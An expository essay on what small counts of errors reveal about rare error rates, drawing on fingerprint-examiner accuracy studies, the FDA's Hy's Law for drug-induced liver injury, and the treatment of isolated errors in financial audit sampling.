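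Some critics would count inconclusive answers as errors, because an unsure examiner can avoid a mistake by declining to answer. That would raise the FBI study's error rate from 0.1% to 11%. Luby and Kadane, using a broader set of the study's comparisons, get 21%. They consider this treatment extreme, since some prints are too poor for anyone to judge, and suggest looking at who gave the inconclusive answers. The cause is probably the examiners if a few of them gave nearly all of these answers, and the prints if everyone was unsure about the same few. Luby and Kadane estimate the examiners' share by calculating how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and between items, then dividing the variance between examiners by the sum of the two variances.

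The choice makes little difference for the FBI study's false positives, because the gap between 0.15% and 0.17% is much smaller than the chance variation in a rate based on six errors.

### One in 18

PCAST found only one other study that met its standards, a 2014 test by the Miami-Dade Police Department. David Kaye reproduces PCAST's table of the results in *On a "Ridiculous" Estimate of an "Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons"* (2016). The table's upper bounds are one-sided 95% limits, calculated by the exact method.

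| Study | False identifications / conclusive answers | Estimated rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 / 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 / 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without alleged clerical errors | 7 / 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

PCAST recommended telling jurors that only two properly designed studies existed, and that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 in one and 1 in 18 in the other. That same month the law professor Brandon Garrett presented the second upper bound as the study's result, writing in the Washington Post that the report highlighted a study "showing a 1 in 18 error rate". Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist at the University of Lausanne, called the figure ridiculous.

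The Miami-Dade examiners compared each latent print with prints from three people. *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination* (Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann, 2018) reports that 35 of the 42 errors picked the right person but the wrong finger. These might be clerical errors, or the person's fingers might have similar patterns. PCAST objected to removing them because researchers should not discard errors after seeing the results, and clerical errors happen in real cases too. But picking the wrong finger of the right person would rarely implicate an innocent person. If the 35 had been random slips in recording the answer, most would have named one of the other two people, who had 20 of the 29 wrong fingers. Only four errors named another person when the right person's prints were available.

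Ausdemore and colleagues also found that the numerator and denominator did not match. Of the 42 errors, 39 happened when the right person was among the three, but the denominator left out all the correct answers from those comparisons. It included only the 42 errors and the 953 correct exclusions made when the right person was absent. Dividing the 42 errors by all 3,687 conclusive answers gives 1.1%, and adding the inconclusive answers to the denominator gives 0.9%.

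Those lower rates also have a problem, because they combine comparisons that included the right person's prints with comparisons that did not. The second kind is closest to the situation of a defendant who did not leave the print. In those comparisons, the examiners made three false identifications in 956 conclusive answers, or 1 in 319, with an upper bound of about 1 in 120. That rate is higher than the FBI study's, as one would expect when each answer involves three people's prints instead of one.

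Kaye, a law professor, objected that PCAST gave the two studies equal weight although the FBI's was plainly better designed, and that its figure of 1 in 18 included the alleged clerical errors. Kaye also argued that jurors would hear the upper bounds but not the best estimates, and that a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would catch most errors. The objection about upper bounds seems the most serious, given what happened in the Washington Post. PCAST could have met it by putting the estimate and the counts next to each bound.

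Kaye also acknowledged that the bounds cover only sampling error, and he considered extrapolation from experiments to practice a larger source of uncertainty. Later results support him. Sampling error could double the FBI study's rate, from 1 in 604 to 1 in 306. But Quigley-McBride and Blackall's 2025 review of the field, *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, cites another test with false positive rates of 15.9% and higher, about a hundred times the FBI study's rate. The review also reports that examiners make more errors on close non-matches, which are prints from different people that look very similar.

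### The examiner who made most of the errors

Searches of larger databases should turn up more close non-matches. The FBI study drew its nonmated pairs from searches of 580 million fingers, while the FBI's current database holds 1.28 billion, according to the draft instructions for Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022). The Noblis study tested whether the larger database had made false identifications more common.

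*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,224 responses from 156 examiners, each given 80 nonmated and 20 mated pairs. False identifications made up 0.2% of the responses to nonmated pairs. One examiner made most of them, and no two examiners made the same one. The researchers found no evidence that false identifications had increased since the first study.

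To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to nonmated pairs, so a rate that rounds to 0.2% means 18 to 28 false identifications. The total includes cases where the examiner judged the latent print unusable. PCAST's method counts only conclusive answers and would give a rate of about 0.3%, or roughly 1 in 350.

The same count for the first study is 6 in 5,543, or 0.11%, so the rate seems to have nearly doubled. But one participant got at least 10 of about 80 nonmated pairs wrong. Without that participant, at most 13 errors remain in about 11,300 responses, which is no more than 0.11%, so the whole apparent increase could come from one person.

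*A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) points out that answers from the same participant are related in most studies of this kind. An interval that treats every response as independent ignores this. Suppose, for illustration, that the second study had 24 errors, 13 by one examiner and one each by 11 others. Treating the 11,394 responses as independent gives an exact 95% interval of 0.13% to 0.31%. A calculation by examiner instead draws 156 examiners at random, with replacement, from the study's 156, keeps each one's answers together, and repeats this many times. The examiner with 13 errors is missing from 37% of these samples and appears at least twice in 26% of them. The middle 95% of the resulting error rates runs from about 0.05% to 0.47%, a range more than twice as wide as the first interval.

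Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because it assumes that examiners like this one make up 1 in 156 of the profession. Finding one such examiner among 156 gives an exact interval for that share of about 1 in 6,200 to 1 in 28. More comparisons by the same examiners would hardly narrow this interval, so researchers would have to test more examiners.

Errors were much less clustered in the first study. If six errors were spread at random among 169 examiners, at least one examiner would have two or more about 9% of the time, so it is not surprising that one examiner made two. Calculating by examiner makes the variance only about 1.3 times as large, compared with about seven times in the illustration for the second study.

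Simply dropping the error-prone participant would be wrong. That person may have misunderstood the software or rushed through an unpaid test, but may also work just as badly on real cases. A court would be better informed by two error rates, one averaged over everyone tested and one for the other 155 participants, than by either alone.

### One examiner in one case

A juror wants to know whether a particular examiner is wrong about a particular print, but the studies provide much less information about that than about the average error rate across examiners. In the first study, each examiner saw about 33 nonmated pairs, and Ulery and colleagues concluded that individual false positive rates were too low to measure precisely. By the rule of three, an examiner with no errors in 33 comparisons could still have a false positive rate as high as 9%. Showing that one examiner's rate is below 1 in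 604 would take about 1,800 comparisons without an error.

The risk of a false identification also depends on the print. Of the five latent prints behind the six errors, four were on galvanized metal, compared with 18% of all the nonmated latent prints. Many of these images had light ridges where examiners expect dark ones. If prints on this metal also made up 18% of the comparisons, examiners made false identifications in at least 0.5% of comparisons involving the metal and less than 0.1% of the others. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the errors, so it needs to be tested on new data. Still, an average error rate for all surfaces may be too high for a clear print on glass and too low for a poor one on metal.

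The share of identifications that are wrong depends not only on the false positive rate but also on the base rate, here the share of pairs that are mated. In an article on the first study's legacy, the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, treated the 0.1% false positive rate as if it were the share of identifications that are wrong. In the second study, examiners identified 62.6% of mated pairs and 0.2% of nonmated ones, which gives a Bayes factor of about 310. The table applies this factor to different mixes of mated and nonmated pairs.

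| Share of pairs that are mated | Share of identifications that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% |

In the first study, 70% of the pairs were mated and 99.8% of identifications were correct. Mated pairs are common when police already suspect someone for other reasons, and much rarer when a computer search supplies the candidates. An identification that began with a search therefore needs more support from other evidence.

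Test conditions differ from casework in ways that could raise or lower the false identification rate. The FBI researchers chose difficult pairs of prints, which would raise it. But Quigley-McBride and Blackall note that examiners may be more cautious when they know they are being tested, and that the prints in such studies tend to be better than those from crime scenes. In real cases, examiners may also know things about the suspect that influence their judgement.

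Another problem is that published error rates are too low if examiners skip the comparisons they would have got wrong. In *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, Khan and Carriquiry (2023) looked at a test of palm-print comparisons. In the part used to calculate the false positive rate, 44% of the examiners who had agreed to take part returned no answers. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that rates reported as low as 0.4% could be at least 8.4%. That estimate depends heavily on what their models assume about the missing answers. They do not present the models as a solution, and want researchers to publish enough data for others to make better estimates.

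These problems remain even when a study meets PCAST's criteria, such as having independent researchers. Neither the examiners who volunteer for a test nor the pairs they compare are random samples of the profession and its cases, so the study cannot provide an error rate for the whole discipline. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) observes that many researchers assume it can.

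### What a second examiner adds

In the first study, an average of 23 examiners saw each pair. The six pairs that had produced false identifications therefore received about 130 answers from other examiners, none of whom repeated the error. Most examiners correctly excluded five of the pairs, and most found the sixth inconclusive. Ulery and colleagues concluded that blind verification, in which a second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first one's answer, would have caught all six errors.

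With no repeats in 130 answers, the chance that a second examiner repeats a false identification could still be as high as 2.3%. In the second study, about 75 examiners saw each nonmated pair, and at least 18 errors were each made by only one examiner. That gives more than 1,300 other answers without a repeat and lowers the upper bound to about 0.23%. If the second examiner identifies true matches as often as the first, a second blind identification multiplies the odds of a match by at least 270. In the last row of the table, it would raise the probability of a match from 24% to about 99%.

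That figure may be too optimistic for the cases that matter most. One participant made most of the second study's errors, and other examiners had no particular reason to repeat them, but two prints that look alike could mislead both examiners. Two examiners working separately on pairs with an average false positive rate of 15.9% would both make the false identification at least 2.5% of the time, and more often if a few of the pairs caused most of the errors.

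Wrong exclusions provide some evidence that examiners do make the same mistakes. At the first study's rate of 7.5%, two examiners would both wrongly exclude a mated pair 0.56% of the time if their errors were independent. Ulery and colleagues estimated a higher rate, 0.85%, because some pairs were harder than others. In the second study, other examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions.

Blind verification also takes more work than the usual open kind. If a laboratory sends only identifications for a second opinion, the second examiner knows what the first one concluded. To keep the check blind, the laboratory must also send exclusions and inconclusive comparisons. Quigley-McBride and Blackall report that existing standards allow both blind and open verification, so "a second examiner verified the match" may mean only that a colleague who knew the first examiner's conclusion agreed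 with it. In the Madrid case, two more FBI examiners confirmed the false identification.

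## One or two liver injuries in a drug trial

A few thousand comparisons were enough to produce some false identifications by fingerprint examiners, so researchers could measure the rate directly. Drug trials are usually too small to measure the rate of severe liver damage this way. A company seeking approval for a new drug has typically given it to 1,000 to 3,000 people. Most drugs withdrawn because of liver damage caused a death or a transplant in at most 1 patient in 10,000. In *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore advises companies to look for a milder injury that is roughly ten times as common.

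### Hy's Law

The advice goes back to Hyman "Hy" Zimmerman, an American liver specialist. He observed that 10% to 50% of patients died when a drug damaged their liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice. Robert Temple of the FDA named this Hy's Law. Zimmerman objected to the name but agreed with the principle, according to *Evolution of the Food and Drug Administration Approach to Liver Safety Assessment* (Senior, 2014), a history by one of the agency's liver specialists.

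The rule combines two blood tests. Injured liver cells leak an enzyme called ALT, so a high ALT level suggests damage. But many drugs raise ALT without doing lasting harm. Tacrine, for example, raises it in up to half of patients without causing severe injury. The second test measures bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice, to show whether the liver is still working. A healthy liver can clear far more bilirubin than it needs to, so when liver damage makes bilirubin build up, the damage is already extensive.

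FDA's definition has three parts:

- More patients on the drug than on a placebo or harmless comparison drug have ALT, or a similar enzyme called AST, at three or more times the upper limit of normal.
- At least one of these patients also has bilirubin above twice the upper limit, without an early rise in alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that points to blocked bile flow.
- Nothing else explains the injury, such as viral hepatitis, an existing liver disease or another drug.

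Zimmerman never set numerical thresholds for Hy's law. The ones in use came from expert opinion at a 1978 conference. Senior (2006), in *How can 'Hy's law' help the clinician?*, conceded that extensive data had not yet validated the rule, and Reuben (2008), in *Hy's Law Explained*, preferred to call it "Hy's Hypothesis".

FDA estimates that a drug causes at least one severe injury, meaning liver failure that ends in death or a transplant, for every ten Hy's Law cases. Patient registries broadly support this. Reuben reports that 11.7% of jaundiced patients with liver-cell injury in a Spanish registry died or needed a transplant. In Sweden the figure was about 13% for liver-cell injury and 9% for all severe drug-induced liver injuries. The newest test, *Refinement of Hy Law Using the Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network Database* (2024), found 11.1% among American patients under a strict definition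 of liver-cell injury and 7.9% under the definition associated with the FDA. Some drugs that caused this kind of injury had much lower death rates, so one in ten is an average across drugs with quite different risks.

### What two cases predict

The FDA calls one Hy's Law case in a company's trials "worrisome" and considers two "highly predictive" of the drug's potential to cause severe liver injury in a larger population. Estimating how often it would do so requires a separate calculation.

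The wording has not changed since 2009. FDA was preparing an update two years later, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Open To Revising Guidance On Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, but it still lists the July 2009 version as final. FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) lists the guidance its drug centre planned to publish during the year and includes no revision. The four topics the centre added in July, which Eglovitch (2026) describes in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, do not include one either.

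Suppose a trial finds two Hy's Law cases among 2,000 patients who took the drug. The estimated rate is 1 in 1,000, with an exact 95% interval from about 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 280. If the true rate of severe injury is a tenth of that estimate, or 1 in 10,000, there is an 82% chance that a trial of this size will have no severe injuries. To show directly that the rate of severe injury is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients with no severe injuries.

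If a million people then took the drug, about 100 of them would suffer severe injury. With only two cases observed, the interval around that estimate runs from 12 to 360, even if the ratio of one in ten is exactly right. For some drugs that ratio is badly wrong. Zimmerman put the death rate for halothane, an anaesthetic, at about 50%, and two cases in 2,000 patients on a drug like that would imply severe injury in 1 in 2,000. The method requires a measurement of how often the milder injury becomes severe, and testers of AI models can seldom make the equivalent measurement for the failures they find.

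The FDA uses the same ratio when a trial finds no Hy's Law cases. If none occur among 3,000 patients, the rule of three puts the rate of such cases below 1 in 1,000, so the rate of severe injury is below about 1 in 10,000.

In both calculations the denominator should include only patients who took the drug long enough to be at risk. Ximelagatran, an anticoagulant, caused no excess liver injuries in short trials after joint surgery, but in longer trials ALT typically rose one to six months after patients started taking it. If only 500 of the 2,000 patients in the example had taken the drug for more than a month, and the injury takes that long to develop, the two cases would imply severe injury in 1 of every 2,500 patients. Trial doctors also stop treatment when blood tests look dangerous, which probably prevents some severe injuries that would happen in ordinary use.

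### Why so small a count carries weight

Two cases would mean little if patients often met the criteria by chance. In the ximelagatran trials, 5 of 6,230 patients on the comparison treatment, or about 1 in 1,250, had both ALT and bilirubin above the thresholds. At that rate, a 2,000-patient trial of a drug that never harmed the liver would still include two or more such patients almost half the time. Blood tests alone therefore cannot justify FDA's wording.

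Reviewing each case for other causes makes the number of cases more informative. Suppose doctors find another cause for nine in ten of these background cases. A harmless drug would then produce at least one unexplained case in 15% of trials of 2,000 patients, but two or more in only 1.2%. If 1 new drug in 20 causes Hy's Law cases in 1 patient in 1,000, and the others cause none, the probability that a drug is harmful is about 9% after a single unexplained case and 74% after two or more. The nine in ten and the 1 in 20 are assumptions, but under many other plausible values the second case would still raise the probability far more than the first.

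Real reviews can remove even more. *Hepatic outcomes among adults taking duloxetine*, a study of US insurance claims, began with possible liver injuries in patients on the antidepressant and in a comparison group. Doctors reviewed 716 of these possible injuries and confirmed 54. They found another cause for 35 of the 54 and judged 18 to be possibly or definitely due to a drug. Insurance codes are a much cruder starting point than a trial's blood tests, so these proportions would not apply to a trial.

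The requirement for an excess of milder injuries adds evidence from many more patients. In the longer trials, ALT exceeded three times the upper limit of normal in 7.6% of patients on ximelagatran and 1.1% of those on warfarin, an older anticoagulant. In every example FDA knew of, the few Hy's Law cases came with such an excess. Two jaundiced patients in a trial without one would be much weaker evidence against the drug.

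A raised ALT is far too common to be a good warning by itself, for the same base-rate reason as in newborn screening. Senior calculates that if 1 person in 1,000 has a drug-induced injury, a test can wrongly flag only about 1 healthy person in 10,000 for more than 90% of its flags to be correct.

### Four drugs with a known history

The table applies the one-in-ten ratio to the trial counts that FDA reports for four drugs.

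| Drug | Hy's Law cases in trials | Severe injury expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilevalol (blood pressure) | 2 in about 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | FDA did not approve it; a study in Portugal, where it was on sale, revealed fatal liver injury |
| Bromfenac (pain) | 2 in 1,195 | 1 in 6,000 | Liver failure in about 1 in 10,000 users; off the US market within a year |
| Troglitazone (diabetes) | 2 in 2,510 | 1 in 12,600 | FDA analysed 94 reports of liver failure; off the US market in 2000 |
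| Ximelagatran (blood clots) | 13 in about 7,000 | 1 in 5,400 | At least one death from liver injury in trials; off the market in 22 countries in 2006 |

The rule correctly identified all four drugs as dangerous. The agreement on rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because two cases are compatible with a wide range of rates. For bromfenac, the interval for severe injury runs from about 1 in 49,000 to 1 in 1,700, so an observed rate of 1 in 10,000 is only a weak test of the ratio.

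The FDA knew about the two bromfenac cases when it approved the drug in July 1997, so it limited approval to short-term use. But doctors prescribed it for longer to patients with arthritis. Senior counts four deaths and eight liver transplants before the manufacturer withdrew the drug the following June. All the severe cases involved more than ten days of treatment.

The FDA sent doctors four letters urging regular blood tests for patients taking troglitazone, but the letters had little effect on what doctors did. Testing would have given only partial protection. In 19 of the 94 reported cases of liver failure, the patient went from normal test results to irreversible injury in less than a month, the recommended interval between tests.

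James Lewis, a liver specialist who had studied under Zimmerman, thought an FDA advisory committee had been too cautious in opposing approval of ximelagatran. He warned against reading too much into Hy's Law and recommended regular ALT tests for patients. Senior replied that such testing had already failed with troglitazone, and that ximelagatran's main attraction was sparing patients the blood tests that warfarin requires. The later injuries in a 35-day surgical trial, which led to the drug's withdrawal, support Senior's position.

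### Did the drug cause this injury?

No blood test or biopsy can prove that a drug damaged a liver, because the damage can resemble almost any liver disease. Doctors therefore have to rule out other causes. They compare the date the patient started the drug with the date the blood tests changed, test for viral hepatitis, look for gallstones and tumours, and ask about alcohol, herbal products and other medicines. *Idiosyncratic DILI* found possible alternative causes in 34% of 13,336 suspected drug injuries from 22 published series.

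Senior describes a 78-year-old man on warfarin whose blood tests crossed both thresholds during a trial. His records revealed an undiagnosed pancreatic cancer, which killed him soon afterwards. For this reason Senior objects to the phrase "Hy's Law chemistries", which some company statisticians use for blood results that nobody has investigated. He also thinks reviewers should not dismiss a case as "confounded" just because another cause is possible, since that is true of nearly all cases. The reviewer should estimate how likely the drug is to be responsible. Senior calls the drug a "probable" cause above 50%, "very likely" above 75% and "almost certain" above 95%.

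Giving the patient the drug again to test whether it caused the injury is risky, because the second reaction can be much worse than the first. If the patient tolerates it, the drug may still have caused the first injury, because many livers adapt. Most people whose livers react to isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, recover fully or get better while still taking it. Published reports are also a poor guide, because they favour patients whose injury came back, according to *IQ DILI Consensus Opinion* (2025).

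The most widely used formal method, the Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM), gives points for features such as timing and the exclusion of other causes. *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury* explains that earlier methods ended in undefined words such as "suggestive", which assessors interpreted differently. *RUCAM-ascertained immunology and autoimmunity specifics of six idiosyncratic drug-induced liver injury types* repeats supporters' argument that RUCAM's objective criteria should leave little or no variation between assessors.

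Actual agreement has been much lower. Don Rockey and colleagues reported in 2010 on 187 patients in the US Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network who had taken a single suspect drug. Reviewers sorted each case into one of five categories, from unlikely to definite. They all initially chose the same category in 27% of cases using their own judgement and in 19% using RUCAM. Complete agreement is a demanding standard, since "probable" against "highly likely" counts as a disagreement. A European registry described in *A new framework for advancing in drug‐induced liver injury research* uses both methods. At least three clinicians from outside the patient's hospital review each case, and their consensus overrides the RUCAM score.

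When there are only two cases, reclassifying one halves the count. Suppose each case has a 75% chance of being drug-induced and the two judgements are independent. The chance that the drug caused both injuries is 56%, but the chance that it caused at least one is 94%. We can therefore be more confident that the drug can injure the liver than about how often it does. The judgements may not be independent, however, because a reviewer who has blamed the drug for one injury may be quicker to blame it for the next. Hiding which treatment each patient received would reduce this problem, much as hiding the staff rota does when pathologists classify hospital deaths.

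When a randomised trial has enough cases, comparing its groups gives an estimate of how many the drug caused, without requiring a judgement about each patient. In the ximelagatran trials, 37 patients on the drug crossed both thresholds. At the comparison group's rate, about 6 would have done so anyway, so the drug probably caused about 31 of the cases. FDA used only the 13 cases for which reviewers had found no other explanation, and estimated that 1 in 5,400 patients would have a severe injury. That estimate was probably too low, because the drug may still have injured patients who had another possible cause. Using 31 cases raises it to about 1 in 2,300. The comparison is of little use with two cases, because chance alone would put both in the drug group one time in four if the groups were equal in size.

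A single report from ordinary use is even harder to interpret. In 2026 an FDA database received a report of liver failure in someone taking Foundayo, Eli Lilly's new weight-loss pill. Lilly concluded that the drug was not responsible, according to BioSpace's *Foundayo's liver failure blip weighs down Lilly shares but analysts unconcerned*. The report arrived within days of the drug going on sale, whereas drug-induced liver injury often takes weeks to appear. Lilly also said that its trials had found no Hy's Law cases in 11,000 patients. If all of them took the drug long enough, this result puts the rate of severe injury below about 1 in 37,000, which would still allow 27 cases in a million users.

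### False alarms and missed drugs

FDA wrote in 2009 that it knew of no drug with Hy's Law cases that had later proved safe for the liver in wider use. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a drug the agency rejects may never reach wider use. After a single case in trials of tasosartan, a blood pressure drug, FDA asked for much more trial data and the drug's development ended, so nobody found out whether the alarm was false. Even if the four drugs in the table were a random sample of those with two or more cases, four correct predictions out of four would be compatible with a false alarm share of up to 53%.

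By 2014, according to Senior, no drug approved after 1997 had left the US market because of liver damage. An accurate rule would produce that record, but so would an overcautious one that kept harmless drugs from patients.

Almomen, Almaghrabi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Indicators of Hepatotoxicity-Related Post-Marketing Regulatory Actions*, attempted a wider test with 192 drugs approved between 2011 and 2016. Regulators later acted over liver safety, usually by changing the label or withdrawing the drug, on 14 of the 48 drugs with high-grade abnormalities in trials and 3 of the other 144. Yet the adjusted analysis gave the 48 drugs a lower risk of action, with an interval too wide to support any conclusion. A reversal that large suggests an error in the figures. The study also used grades of blood results instead of reviewed cases, so it did not really test Hy's Law.

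For individual patients, false alarms are normal. *Biomarkers in DILI* notes that most people who meet the criteria recover fully, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that researchers using the Spanish registry found FDA's definition less specific for predicting liver failure. The rule is still a useful warning about drugs, because a drug that destroys the liver of one in ten patients who develop jaundice is dangerous even though the other nine survive. Whether such a drug should stay on sale depends on its benefits. Reuben lists diclofenac and labetalol among the drugs with Hy's Law cases that doctors still prescribe.

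The rule can also miss a dangerous drug, because it leaves out injuries that mainly block the flow of bile. These injuries are usually less deadly. In the American network, 2.0% of jaundiced patients with bile-flow or mixed injuries died or needed a transplant, compared with 11.1% of those with liver-cell injury. But they can still kill, as shown by avacopan, a treatment for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. FDA has identified 76 liver injuries that the drug probably or possibly caused, including eight deaths. Of the 60 patients with enough laboratory data, 38 had a bile-flow or mixed pattern. In January 2026, the agency asked the manufacturer, Amgen, to withdraw avacopan, partly because of liver damage, and Amgen refused, according to BioSpace's *FDA Ties Amgen's Rare Inflammatory Disease Drug to Eight Deaths*.

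## A single error in a financial audit sample

A company may record hundreds of thousands of transactions a year, and its auditor checks a small sample of them. If one turns out to be wrong, auditing standards make it difficult for the auditor to set the error aside as a one-off, even after finding its cause. Doctors reviewing a drug trial, by contrast, discount a liver injury once they trace it to hepatitis.

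Auditors use samples in tests of details, to look for wrong amounts in the accounts, and in tests of controls, to check whether staff followed a procedure meant to prevent wrong amounts, such as having a manager approve every payment. Each failure to follow the procedure is a deviation. The auditor decides beforehand on a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate at which the control would still be reliable enough. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a tolerable rate of 5% or less may be reasonable if the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more if the auditor also relies on other tests. The rates can be this high because a deviation is often harmless, as when a proper payment has no recorded approval.

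### One deviation in 60

Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%, and tests 60 randomly chosen payments. The confidence limits below are exact and one-sided.

| Deviations in 60 | 95% upper limit on the rate | Chance of this many or fewer if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 19% |
| 2 | 10.1% | 42% |

With no deviations in the sample of 60, the control just passes. One deviation is an observed rate of only 1.7%, but it raises the upper limit to 7.7%, above the 5% tolerance, so the control fails. The PCAOB's example uses the same sample size. It accepts a sample with no deviations and treats two or more as too risky, but does not mention exactly one. Elsewhere, the PCAOB gives 5% to 10% as a risk an auditor might accept of trusting a control too much, and the 19% in the table is well above that.

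One deviation matters so much because auditors usually choose the smallest sample that can pass. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of six large firms and found that they typically planned for no deviations. Their sample sizes ranged from 22 (90% confidence, 10% tolerable rate) to 59 (95% confidence, 5% tolerable rate). With samples this small, auditors often fail good controls. A control with a true deviation rate of 1% would produce at least one deviation in 60 payments 45% of the time. To allow for one deviation, an auditor would have to test 93 payments.

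Two of the firms let auditors double the sample after one deviation and accept the control if they find no more. This works well. With a first sample of 60, a control that fails 5% of the time would pass 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% without the second sample. A control that fails 1% of the time would pass 73% of the time instead of 55%. If the auditor ignored the first deviation, the control with the 5% failure rate would pass 19% of the time. Another firm told Christensen and colleagues that it seldom extends the sample, because more deviations are likely to turn up, and more often changes its planned tests of the accounts themselves.

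### The anomaly rule

Many countries use International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the current British edition, *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)*. That edition defines an anomaly as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the errors in the population.

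Auditors must investigate the nature and cause of every error they find. They may treat one as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after further work has given them a high degree of certainty that it does not affect the rest of the population. They can then leave it out when they project the sample's errors onto the whole account. But unless the company corrects the error, they still add its amount to the total error.

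The standard does not list the further work, which depends on the error. Suppose an auditor finds that a company billed a customer twice, and the company says a computer crash on 3 March caused the error. The auditor would want system logs that confirm the crash and connect it to the second bill. The auditor would then check every invoice from that day and look for other crashes during the year. Something else might also cause double billing, so the best check would be a computer search for duplicates among all the year's invoices, which does not depend on the company's explanation being right.

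Similarly, under ISA 530, a sampled item counts as an error if the company has lost the paperwork for it and the auditor cannot check it by other means.

### Why the burden lies on whoever calls an error isolated

When the IAASB redrafted the standard, some respondents complained that "extremely rare" and "high degree of certainty" were excessive. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008), a staff paper, explains why the board kept both phrases. An anomaly comes from an event that does not recur, so it should be extremely rare by definition, and without an explicit duty to prove that an error is an anomaly, auditors might wrongly dismiss errors. The board also deleted a draft warning that anomalies are harder to establish in small samples, because it feared auditors would conclude that an error in a large sample was easier to dismiss as an anomaly.

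Auditors also have a statistical reason to doubt that a single error is isolated. If only one of 10,000 transactions is wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it. If 100 are wrong, the chance of finding exactly one is 33%. Finding one error therefore multiplies the odds that there are 100 errors rather than one by about 55. An auditor who calls the error isolated is claiming that the sample happened to include the only one, and needs evidence strong enough to make such an unlikely event believable.

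An error can also be unique in its details and still belong to a large class. *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts* (Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues, 2004) recounts an example that Burgstahler and Jiambalvo gave in 1986. An urn contains black balls, which are correct items, and red balls, which are errors. The auditor draws some of each, plus one red cube. If the auditor assumes that the urn contains no other odd shapes, the cube adds only one to the estimated number of errors. But the urn may also contain red cones and discs that the sample missed. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo argued that "no two errors are truly identical", so an auditor who wants to call an error unique will always find something unique about it.

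Wheeler, Dusenbury and Reimers defended isolating some errors. If a sample of 1 item in 100 catches the only error in the population, projecting it produces an estimate of 100 errors. When one-off errors are scarce, an estimate that leaves them out is too low on average but varies less, and its average squared error can be smaller. Hendriks and colleagues were not persuaded, and I think they were right, because squared error treats estimates that are too high and too low as equally bad, while an auditor worries mainly about approving accounts that contain too much error. The argument also requires the auditor to know that one-off errors are scarce, which is the point in dispute.

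### How isolated errors let bad accounts through

The Netherlands Court of Audit had a long-running dispute with government audit departments over this practice, and brought the dispute to a week-long mathematics workshop. Hendriks and colleagues begin with an account of €1 million in which the auditor will accept up to €40,000 of error. The auditor samples 100 individual euros, so each sampled euro stands for €10,000. This common method gives large items a greater chance of selection.

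The sample contains one error, so the 95% upper limit on the total error is 4.75 × €10,000 = €47,500, and the auditor cannot approve the account. But this kind of error can occur only in personnel costs, which make up €200,000 of the account. The auditor checks all of them and finds only the original error of €5,000. The other €800,000 had no errors in its 80 sampled euros, so its upper limit is 3 × €10,000 = €30,000. The upper limit on the total error is now €5,000 + €30,000 = €35,000, and the auditor can approve the account.

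If the auditor had divided the account into these two parts before sampling, the result would be sound. Hendriks and colleagues show that with two such parts the chance of approving an account with too much error stays below 5%, unless the sample is more than twice the minimum size. But if there are many parts and the auditor removes every one in which an error turned up, the sample from the rest is certain to be clean, so the usual limit for a clean sample is no longer valid.

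Hendriks and colleagues calculated the effect for an account in which 5% of the money was wrong, spread evenly, when the limit was 4%. With a sample of about 120, the chance of wrongly approving the account was 0.2% if it was divided into two parts, 23% for 11 parts and 59% for 17. In their most extreme case, an auditor who regards every error as unique and confines it to its own €1,000 slice of the account would almost always approve an account with 11% of its money wrong. They were looking for bad cases, so these figures show how badly the practice can go wrong and don't measure its usual effect.

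### The US standard and what auditors do

The PCAOB's standard has no exception for anomalies. The auditor projects the errors found in the sample to all the items the sample came from. In the standard's example, an auditor tests 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects an overstatement of $60,000. If the tolerable amount were $50,000, the projected overstatement would exceed it. The auditor must also consider the cause of the errors, and fraud ordinarily calls for a wider inquiry than a mistake does.

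The large firms' policies vary more than either standard would suggest. All six generally require projection, but only one told Christensen and colleagues that it bans treating errors as anomalies. Another said that its auditors isolate errors less than half the time when they sample account balances, and need not consult anyone outside the team. Isolating an error should be extremely rare, and although "less than half" could mean that, the wording suggests it happens more often. A respondent also said that teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small. Christensen and colleagues say that earlier research, including Elder and Allen's *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors* (1998), and PCAOB inspection reports from 2008 point to the same problem.

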